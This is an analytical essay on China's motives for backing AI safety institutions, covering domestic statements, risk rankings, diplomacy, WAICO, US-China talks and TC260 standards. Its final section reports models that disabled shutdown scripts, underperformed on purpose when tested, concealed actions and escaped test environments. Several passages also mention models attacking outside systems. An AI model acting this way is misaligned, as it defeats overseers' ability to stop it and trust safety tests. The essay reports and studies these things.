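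Lee reads the essay as the clearest evidence that the Party's debate is about control and speed, while the American debate is about safety and speed. On this view, security is the political condition that lets development continue. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control", since a system could obey the Party perfectly and still be very dangerous to everyone else.

Chen's job explains some of this. His ministry catches spies and guards against political threats, so he would naturally put those first. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* reports that he was already warning of rumours and AI-driven "cognitive warfare" in a 2023 article for the regulator's journal. The 2026 essay is therefore strong evidence of what the security organs fear, but weaker evidence of what Xi fears. Still, a powerful minister could write at length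 on AI risk two months after Xi's speech without giving loss of control its own category.

### CAICT's ranking of the risks

CAICT, a CnAISDA member and think tank under the industry ministry, has said fairly precisely where loss of control ranks on its list. It published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the four authors had ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

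The report ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind it. Severe harms that current systems already cause got high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they were likely but less serious. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence got only "medium-low" priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The report rated the harm as very severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

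This position is reasoned, and plenty of Western experts would have agreed with it. But two of the three criteria lower the ranking of any danger from future systems. Multiplying severity by likelihood might give a different ranking, because a harm that is a thousand times worse but a hundred times less likely is still ten times larger on average. The ranking evidently doesn't use this method, or doesn't treat the harm as that large.

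The report says less about extreme risks than CAICT says to foreigners, which is hard to reconcile with the view that concern about risk explains the Party's support. CAICT belongs to a network that called in Paris for the world to prepare for existential risks, and its head had warned about AI-assisted weapons at the 2025 Shanghai conference. Four months later, the report didn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI. The report may have focused on the risks that Chinese companies face in practice, since it observed that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks.

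The ranking may also be out of date. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its set of safety tests to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT probably thought the subject had become more important, although an organisation can prepare tests for a risk it considers remote, and the report had recommended doing so.

### Statements sorted by audience

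MIRI's April 2026 memo has eleven entries on Chinese willingness to cooperate on AI. Little of this evidence comes from texts written for domestic readers.

| Speaker and audience | Entries |
|---|---|
| Officials addressing foreign governments or international forums | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos; Xi's agreement with President Biden on nuclear weapons; Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council; the Global AI Governance Initiative; the Bletchley Declaration |
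| An official addressing a mixed audience in China | Premier Li Qiang at the 2025 Shanghai conference |
| Experts, mostly in international settings | CnAISDA and its leaders; Zeng Yi at the Security Council; Zeng's signatures on open letters and an interview; Xiao Qian of Tsinghua on trust between China and the United States |
| The leadership addressing the Party and state | The Third Plenum decision |

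The Third Plenum decision was the only entry on MIRI's list that was neither a statement to foreigners nor one by an independent-minded expert, and MIRI knew of it through The Economist. MIRI dropped it from the July 2026 edition, which added Xi's Shanghai speech. MIRI had good reason to collect diplomatic statements, because it was looking for signs that China would cooperate. But the length of the list is not a good measure of the evidence about what worries the Party.

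Some of the strongest official language in the list is also among the earliest. In July 2023 Zhang Jun told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. Xi didn't publicly mention loss of control over AI for another three years. Diplomats had apparently learned to use this language well before the top leader did, as we would expect if the participation explanation were right. But they could also have taken the idea from the science ministry's 2021 norms, which were written for Chinese readers.

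The list should also include several domestic texts, namely the 2024 People's Daily article, the two Politburo sessions, Xi's remarks at the science conference and, although he is an adviser, Xue Lan's People's Daily interview. These make the domestic record more substantial, but most of it is still brief or general, and the clearest references to loss of control date from 2026.

Scholars writing in Chinese have sometimes been much blunter. In an academic essay that Concordia AI described in late 2025, Zhou Hui, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival. He wanted the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development of dangerous systems. He was writing for Chinese lawyers and officials, so he wasn't trying to impress foreigners. But he admitted that Chinese legal scholars disagreed even about whether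 the country needed a general AI law.

At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organises, an expert group co-led by Zeng Yi published a report on threats to human survival, with proposals for halting the use of models in an emergency. Official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, and not yet top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk at the conference.

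Officials don't always sound more worried about AI when they talk to foreigners, either. Chen's essay, which gave Chinese readers a long list of AI's dangers, went online on 13 September 2026. The next day, the foreign ministry rebuked Dario Amodei for "fearmongering", as The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* reports. If Beijing's only aim were to look responsible on AI safety, the ministry's spokesman would have responded more mildly. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

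### Real concern or political control

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* remarks that once or twice a year, usually after a speech by Xi, observers conclude that China has been converted to AI safety. Sheehan argued more cautiously in 2024 that scientists' worries were "gaining some traction" among top policymakers, and he took the plenum decision as the best sign of this. He told Colville that the phrase "AI safety" in Party documents was moving closer to its Western meaning. He also cited a familiar Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and thought that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety.

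In September 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued the opposite in *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026). He says Chinese policymakers worry mostly about political and social risks. They don't want AI to create fake videos of leaders, say the wrong things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, make people emotionally dependent on chatbots, or help start a mass movement against the Party. He thinks this is partly because Chinese companies have less computing power and believe that runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. CAICT gave much the same reason for ranking loss of control so low.

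Chan allows for two growing exceptions: cyberattacks, especially since Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 with much stronger hacking abilities, and AI that escapes control. Chinese state media widely covered an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A senior official at the CAC, the organ most responsible for censorship, later cited such incidents when warning of "extreme loss of control". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) also noted the CAC's new attention to loss of control and to AI-assisted biological threats.

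Sheehan has since moved closer to Chan's view, or at least stressed different facts. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), he said Chinese companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. He thought AI-enabled cyberattacks might become the next threat the Party takes as seriously. Sheehan's 2024 argument concerned the direction of change, while Chan's concerns current priorities, so both can be right. They differ more over how far the change had gone by 2024.

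The plenum decision supports Sheehan on that point, because its drafters separated AI safety from online content when they had no foreign audience to please. Chan has the stronger case on the scale of the concern. In the two years after the decision, Chinese leaders said little in public about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Chan also wrote in August 2026 that policymakers had not taken large-scale risks as seriously until recently. Like Lu's account, this suggests that serious concern came after CnAISDA was approved.

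Chinese policy on climate change suggests how a foreign concern can become a domestic one. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) writes that China joined the main international climate panel in 1988 but for years resisted binding limits on its emissions. Some Chinese commentators even called the low-carbon agenda a Western conspiracy to hold China back. Chan places the turning point around 2006, when twelve government agencies reported, after a four-year study, that climate change was already threatening China's ecosystems and food supply.

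China took part in international climate discussions for nearly two decades before its leaders treated climate change as China's own problem. Its membership in 1988 would have looked like concern to anyone watching only from abroad. An official Chinese study of how AI could cause mass harm inside China, with tasks for named ministries, would be stronger evidence that leaders had come to see AI risk as a domestic problem than another speech in Shanghai would be.

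## China's choices in international AI diplomacy

Chinese leaders can warn about AI and promote it in the same paragraph of a speech or Party document, but in diplomacy they sometimes have to choose. They may be offered a forum that would raise China's standing without making anyone safer, or have to decide whether to accept less influence or a slower industry for the sake of safety. There have been only a few such occasions since 2023, and on most of them China had more than one possible reason for what it did.

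### What China signed and what it didn't

| Date | Text | Main content | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Human control, equal rights to develop AI, a central role for the UN | Wrote it |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, so countries should cooperate | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Governments should work out when a model's risks become severe | Attended, did not sign |
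| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Thirteen points, from infrastructure to norms for using AI | Wrote it |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Outside testing and shared alerts about incidents | Did not sign |

At the Bletchley summit, China signed the declaration alongside the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led China's delegation, told the summit that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. The declaration committed China to nothing specific, so signing it doesn't show whether the government was worried about AI's risks or wanted a say in international AI governance.

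Two weeks earlier, Xi had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which made the same case for equality on China's own terms. He called for testing AI systems according to risk, but also objected to exclusive groups of countries and to "technological monopolies", an obvious reference to American limits on chip sales. China was already complaining about exclusion before any country had announced an AI safety institute.

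The Seoul summit is better evidence of China's motives. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop thresholds for severe risks, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or AI that evades human oversight. China sent a delegation but did not sign, and Beijing seems not to have given a public reason. The statement wasn't binding, so signing would have committed China to little, and India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all signed. If China mainly wanted a seat in international talks, it had reason to sign, and it had even more reason if it mainly feared catastrophe. The refusal fits the standards explanation better, because a threshold can become a test that products have to pass, and Britain and South Korea, as hosts, had led the drafting.

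But China may have objected to its place at the summit. On the first day, in a session without China, ten governments and the EU had agreed to work towards a network of safety institutes. A government that wanted to take part as an equal might have refused to sign the second day's text for that reason alone. Nine months later, in the English version of CnAISDA's launch document, the founders publicly proposed "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic risk, which were close to what their government had declined to endorse.

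They did so in the same week that China signed the Paris summit's final statement, which contained little about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Within nine months, China had declined a text about severe risks and signed one that mostly left them out. If concern about risk explained China's choices, we would expect the opposite, although two texts are a small sample.

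The Paris Call of November 2026 adds almost nothing to this record. Its supporters promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Only six countries signed, and the United States was not among them either.

China had more freedom over the texts it issued at its own conferences. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, lists five aims in the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, with development first and AI safety second. According to Guey and colleagues, the Action Plan of July 2025 placed "safety and controllability" fourth of six principles, after benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty and a development orientation. The drafters evidently wanted to include safety, but they did not put it first in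 either text.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for WAICO on the same day as the Action Plan. AI Safety in China noted that Xi and a vice foreign minister were still promoting WAICO abroad that autumn, with few details. As late as June 2026, it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose.

Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement in July 2026. They included China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 also lists Serbia and Belarus in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. An AI-generated summary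 from Caixin Global adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system, based in Shanghai. Its members are supposed to cooperate on development, innovation, closing the gap in access to AI, governance and standards. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks it is a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a body for setting norms, because governance is only one of its main areas of work. So far, she says, it mostly seems to group together work that China already does with individual developing countries. Outsiders know little about who will pay for it or how it will take decisions.

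Under its founding agreement, WAICO aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi used the same three words at the Politburo's April 2025 study session, so the drafters did not add safety just to please foreigners. According to Tsinghua CISS, a statement by the chair of the Shanghai conference also stressed a safety "bottom line" and cooperation to stop terrorists and criminals from abusing AI. But the leaders who spoke at the launch mostly wanted other things. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Thailand's prime minister wanted to use AI against online fraud.

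WAICO would be an odd choice for a government whose main aim was to prevent loss of control over AI. The companies most likely to build a system that escapes human control are in the United States and China, and only China is a member. WAICO could help its members stop criminals from misusing AI, but it can't coordinate the leading developers. Beijing's alternatives were limited, though. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so a body designed for the leading developers would probably have lacked the most important ones.

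### Comparing WAICO with other bodies

Guey and colleagues tried to measure what WAICO emphasises a month before its founding. They coded fifteen international AI bodies and agreements, including WAICO itself, from public documents. They scored each on how widely it admits members, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. They also gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of these into an index:

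orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2 to +3. Some of the results were:

| Body or agreement | Orientation | Breadth of membership |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
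| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

The paper concludes that WAICO would be the only standing AI organisation that is open to every state, applies no test of political values and has development as its main purpose. It expects developing countries to use WAICO mostly to agree on a common position to take to larger forums. That would support the participation explanation, since China would gain allies for its positions at the UN.

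WAICO is less isolated than they suggest. They count Bletchley, at −1.0, as clearly on the side of rights and safety, but treat UNESCO's recommendation, at +1.0, as near the centre. Applying the same rule to both would put UNESCO's recommendation on the opposite side from Bletchley, close to WAICO.

The index is also a poor guide to how much WAICO's founders care about safety. A body that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, would score 3 − 1 = +2.0, exactly WAICO's score. A body that gave full weight to only two of the first three, and none to safety or rights, would get the same score. The index subtracts safety from development as if the two were opposites, but Chinese officials say they want both.

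The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It relies on the proposal rather than the founding agreement, and compares a broad announcement with finished laws. It uses two axes chosen in advance and does not test whether other coders would give the same scores. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua, CnAISDA's hub, which is relevant but not a reason to reject the scores.

Their three predictions were that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political condition on members, and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders were mostly advanced democracies. The known membership fits the first prediction. It also suggests the second is right, because both Indonesia, which has an elected government, and Laos, a one-party state, joined. The third fits less well. Serbia belongs to both groups and hosted the Partnership's summit in 2024,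 and Brazil also belongs to both if Caixin's list is correct.

### Market or seat

In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer calls WAICO both a deliberate counterweight to the Global Partnership and a route to Chinese technology. She thinks Xi is betting that countries that can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they didn't write will like an alternative based in Shanghai. China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations were not very successful, she notes. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is working.

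Caster worries more about politics than markets. He expects WAICO to train officials, set standards and build networks until state control of information looks normal. This is the political-control explanation applied to diplomacy. It fits WAICO better than CnAISDA, because an organisation that trains foreign regulators could spread Chinese rules on online speech directly.

Xi answers such criticism by saying that WAICO responds to the call of developing countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported him at the Shanghai conference, saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Guterres also warned against leaving AI to a few countries or companies. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan's representative told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments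 of denial of technology".

These replies explain why other countries joined, but they don't contradict Schaefer. China can both give Pakistan a seat and sell it an AI model. The excluded countries have a real grievance, which is partly why the offer is good for Chinese business.

Blablová suggests that we could learn more about Beijing's concern for safety from whether China uses WAICO to hold its own companies' models to strict tests before other members adopt them. China would probably lose some sales by doing so, because studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. A government interested only in markets or influence would have little reason to accept that loss, unless it thought stricter tests would win more customers later.

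### The September 2026 dispute

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, shortly after several American companies had disclosed alarming incidents with their models. According to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the Party-owned newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters, he wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could while keeping American companies ahead of China. He argued that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

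Even a government terrified of AI could have rejected Amodei's proposal, so Beijing's rejection doesn't show that it values influence over safety.

China had little reason to trust the offer. Amodei runs a company and could not commit the United States to anything. The day before Guo spoke, Trump had said that America was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep the lead. After his summit with Xi later that month, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If China had slowed down, it would have done so alone, with no way to check what American laboratories were doing.

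A slowdown would also have frozen China's disadvantage. Trump put the American lead at a year or more. If both countries worked at half speed, a Chinese laboratory one year behind would need two years to reach the current American level. Under Amodei's condition, American companies could speed up again whenever China got close. American export controls already limited how much computing power Chinese companies could buy, so the Chinese government could easily see the proposed slowdown as part of the same policy. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that AI governance must not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recounts a similar, earlier complaint in Chinese state media, which accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

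Launching CnAISDA doesn't show whether Chinese leaders are worried about AI risk, because it required so little that an unworried government could have done it too. China's refusal of Amodei's terms is also weak evidence about what its leaders fear, since accepting them would have required so much that even a worried government would probably have refused.

Guo instead asked only for open and inclusive development. A frightened government could have proposed a slowdown on equal terms, or a limit on one especially dangerous kind of work. Xue Lan had told People's Daily two months earlier that AI improving itself without human engineers was a stage to avoid, so the idea of such a limit was already acceptable in China. Guo's narrower request is weak evidence against strong fear in the government, since spokesmen seldom announce new policies at press briefings.

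Nine days later Amodei made a more modest proposal at the UN Security Council. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then adding a global alert system and ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also asked for fast sharing of incident reports.

At the White House the next day, Xi said that AI must always stay "under human control". Roytburg notes that speakers at the Security Council had just used similar words, which let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi had already used almost the same phrase in his 2023 initiative, so he didn't need to borrow it from them.

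### Talks with the United States

Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Geopolitechs wrote that most Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

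A former American official describes how those talks came about in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Beijing gave the idea a "cold shoulder" at first, partly because it was unhappy about export controls. It changed its mind after realising that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership, and it saw "little downside". This is an American's view of Chinese motives, but the official took part in the diplomacy. The decision also predates CnAISDA's launch. The account closely fits the participation explanation, because Beijing was attracted by the status and had little to lose by agreeing.

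The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. In 2026 they reached three understandings:

| Meeting | What they agreed | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To set up a government dialogue on AI | A Chinese announcement without an agenda |
| September, Washington | To hold the next round in November and create a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements in nearly the same words |
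| November, Shenzhen | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Nothing about the military agreement |

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks agreed in May would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, while China gave no details of its aims. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports more detailed views from Chinese experts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan was open to cooperation on testing and loss of control, but said China would not accept risk rules that the United States had written alone.

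The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, published an essay that week warning that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Four months later the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote an essay that had no category for loss of control. People close to the security agencies were evidently discussing the danger, even if Chen didn't make it one of his main concerns.

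Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. The first session was in September, as part of a regular round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Fudan University analysis had predicted in May that the trade teams would pull the dialogue towards export controls, but it also noted that they had the most regular and stable channel. China's use of trade officials is poor evidence about its motives because the American side used its trade team too.

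After the September summit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported plans to exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" and to set up the incident channel. The White House statement used almost the same wording, except for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government defined an incident in these passages. By Bessent's account, the United States proposed the channel, so China deserves credit for accepting it but not for the idea.

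In early November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to the work of a safety institute than anything in the September statements. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said the two countries should guard against risks but also discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His statement supports the risk and standards explanations about equally.

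The Shenzhen agreement is the hardest to assess. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally about preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

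A written limit on military AI could require China to give up something it values. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. If a limit took away some of that speed and officers objected, their objections would be evidence of a real sacrifice, as the nuclear scientists' objections to the test ban were in 1996. An unwritten promise to involve a human somewhere in a major operation probably doesn't require the army to give up anything.

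### What would count as a costly commitment

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that only pressure through export controls can change its calculations. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* grants that critics may be right that Beijing uses talks as cover for complaints about those controls, but observes that China has paid more attention to AI risks as the technology has improved since 2024.

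The planned US-China incident channel could help test whether China backs CnAISDA only to participate in international AI governance. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and each would probably need technical staff, whom he suggests existing safety institutions could employ. If Beijing gave CnAISDA this work, along with staff and access to company reports, it would have a domestic role that participation alone doesn't explain.

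Using the channel would be a stronger sign of concern about AI risk than setting it up. China gains some prestige from announcing a hotline with the United States, but none from telling its main rival that a Chinese model has escaped its developers' control. A government that didn't fear such accidents would be tempted to keep quiet. But even a prompt warning might be meant mainly to stop Washington from mistaking the accident for an attack, as Xiao's example suggests.

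A Chinese safety concession made in exchange for chips would be much harder to interpret. Analysts have discussed "chips for safety" deals, in which the United States would relax export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, and looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. China might accept strict safety rules even if it cared nothing about AI risk, as long as it wanted the chips more than it disliked the rules. Accepting the same rules without getting chips would be better evidence of concern. A refusal to trade would also be ambiguous, because Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips that Washington already allows them to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

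### Which choices separate the explanations

| Choice | What it favours | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Not signing at Seoul | Standards over risk | China may have resented its lower place at the summit |
| Designing WAICO around access | Participation and standards over risk | The United States would probably not have joined a safety body |
| Agreeing to the 2024 talks when they looked cheap | Participation over risk | The account comes from the American side |
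| Answering Amodei without a counter-offer | Slightly against strong fear | His terms were unacceptable, and a spokesman gave the answer |
| Signing at Bletchley and accepting the incident channel | None | Both were cheap and brought some status |

Seoul and the 2024 talks deserve the most weight in explaining CnAISDA because they came before its launch. On both occasions Beijing was willing to be seen cooperating on catastrophic risk, but did not treat that risk as a reason to accept terms it disliked. This makes it harder to believe that fear was the main reason for approving CnAISDA, though it doesn't show that China's leaders were unconcerned.

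China's later choices are better evidence of how its position has changed. By September 2026 it had agreed to an incident channel with a rival that was still restricting its access to chips, although such restrictions had been one of its reasons for resisting talks at first. China may have become more worried about AI, or it may have become confident enough in its own models to negotiate as an equal. Either change would lead it to accept a channel, but only greater worry would give it a strong reason to report its own failures.

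## Influence over technical standards

China's refusal to sign at Seoul may show that it cares who writes the tests for AI products. If the Party backed CnAISDA to shape these tests, we would expect CnAISDA's members to be writing them and Chinese officials to be promoting them abroad. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a long text on AI safety every September since 2024, but it began doing so before CnAISDA existed.

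### How a national text becomes an international one

A technical standard is a written specification for how to make, test or describe something. A standard for AI might set out which questions a tester should ask a model about nerve agents, and how many refusals count as a pass. Companies can usually ignore a standard until a law, a regulator or a big customer requires them to follow it.

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), though the CAC guides its work on AI. SAC is also China's member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which shares an AI committee, SC 42, with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). To turn a Chinese text into an ISO/IEC standard, SAC must propose it as a new project and win a vote. In a large committee, at least five countries must also assign experts to the work. The experts then rewrite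 the text, often over several years. At the main vote, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, so if 36 countries vote, ten opponents can stop a text.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is easier to influence. Companies such as Huawei can join its study groups and submit proposals themselves. Most technical texts pass without a vote if nobody objects, though countries are free to ignore them.

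Exporters benefit from a common standard because they need fewer tests. Suppose a safety test costs $200,000 and a company sells in twenty countries. If each country requires its own test, the company pays $4 million, but if they all accept the same one, it pays $200,000. Every exporter saves this money, whoever wrote the standard, but companies from the country that wrote it have a further advantage because they probably comply already, while foreign companies may have to redesign their products or pay for patents.

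An international standard also helps to open markets, because World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Whoever writes an AI safety standard decides what "safe" means. A standard for *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, could test whether a model insults national leaders or whether it helps people make nerve agents.

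### China's record abroad

China has had mixed results in these bodies. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use WAPI, its own security standard for Wi-Fi. The United States objected, Beijing postponed the rule, and in 2006 the ISO and IEC members voted WAPI down. In 2019 Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the ITU. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it.

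Other efforts went better. In 2016 the group that sets mobile phone standards chose a coding technique backed by Huawei for 5G's control signals, but a rival technique for the data itself. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. It added that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a Chinese-drafted standard could spread without any Western government accepting it.

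Leadership posts are a poor measure of influence. Chinese officials or executives have headed each of ISO, IEC and the ITU in the past dozen years, but the New IP proposal failed while Zhao Houlin was running the ITU. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei, but the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. International standards also influence China's own. After ISO and IEC published a standard in 2023 on how organisations should manage AI, China adopted it as a national standard.

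Most of these cases concern older technology, so they don't show how much influence China has over tests of frontier AI. The newest evidence mostly concerns China's intentions. At the Shanghai conference of July 2026, the NDRC and other departments published a cooperation plan with eight areas of action, according to a Chinese industry bulletin. The plan lists joint work on rules and standards separately from cooperation on safety, which suggests that the planners want shared standards for more than safety. According to Xinhua, the chair's statement from the conference called for faster work on safety, industry and ethics standards.

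### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024. The framework's stated purpose was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and international organisations, so it was partly a diplomatic text from the start. Geopolitechs compares this version to a declaration and the next to an instruction manual.

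The table shows how the treatment of the gravest risks developed. It draws on Geopolitechs, The Straits Times, Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Version | Misuse | Open models | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | AI could give malicious actors knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons | No full discussion of the risks | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
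| 2.0, September 2025 | Explains how training data and search tools could help terrorists acquire weapons knowledge | Flaws spread to products built on a model, and criminals can train malicious versions | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence; adds a principle of preventing loss of control |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Attackers can launch complex cyberattacks by describing what they want in ordinary language | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy | AI shows signs of improving itself; models may deceive testers, hide abilities or start cyberattacks |

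Some remedies in version 2.0 were specific. The drafters wanted developers to keep sensitive data about weapons out of training and to build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Their answer to the dangers of open models was much weaker. Sheehan and Singer call it unsatisfying because it amounted to saying that someone should assess more thoroughly how flaws spread.

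Version 3.0 has the most detail on models that misbehave. It describes models that received a shutdown command, changed or disabled the script that would have stopped them, and kept working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. Version 3.0 says this behavior makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

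They attribute these cases to industry reports and name no company. Several incidents of this kind in 2026 involved American models, but the problem isn't only American. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a British AISI test environment in August.

The drafters listed such behaviour among AI's "inherent" risks, along with made-up answers and biased data. Version 1.0 had treated AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario. The newer text is more useful to engineers, because a developer can test whether a model tampers with its own shutdown script but can do little about an extreme scenario.

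The preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction go beyond what they can foresee and control. This call for vigilance is weaker than the position of Xue Lan, who had called AI that improves itself without human engineers a stage to avoid.

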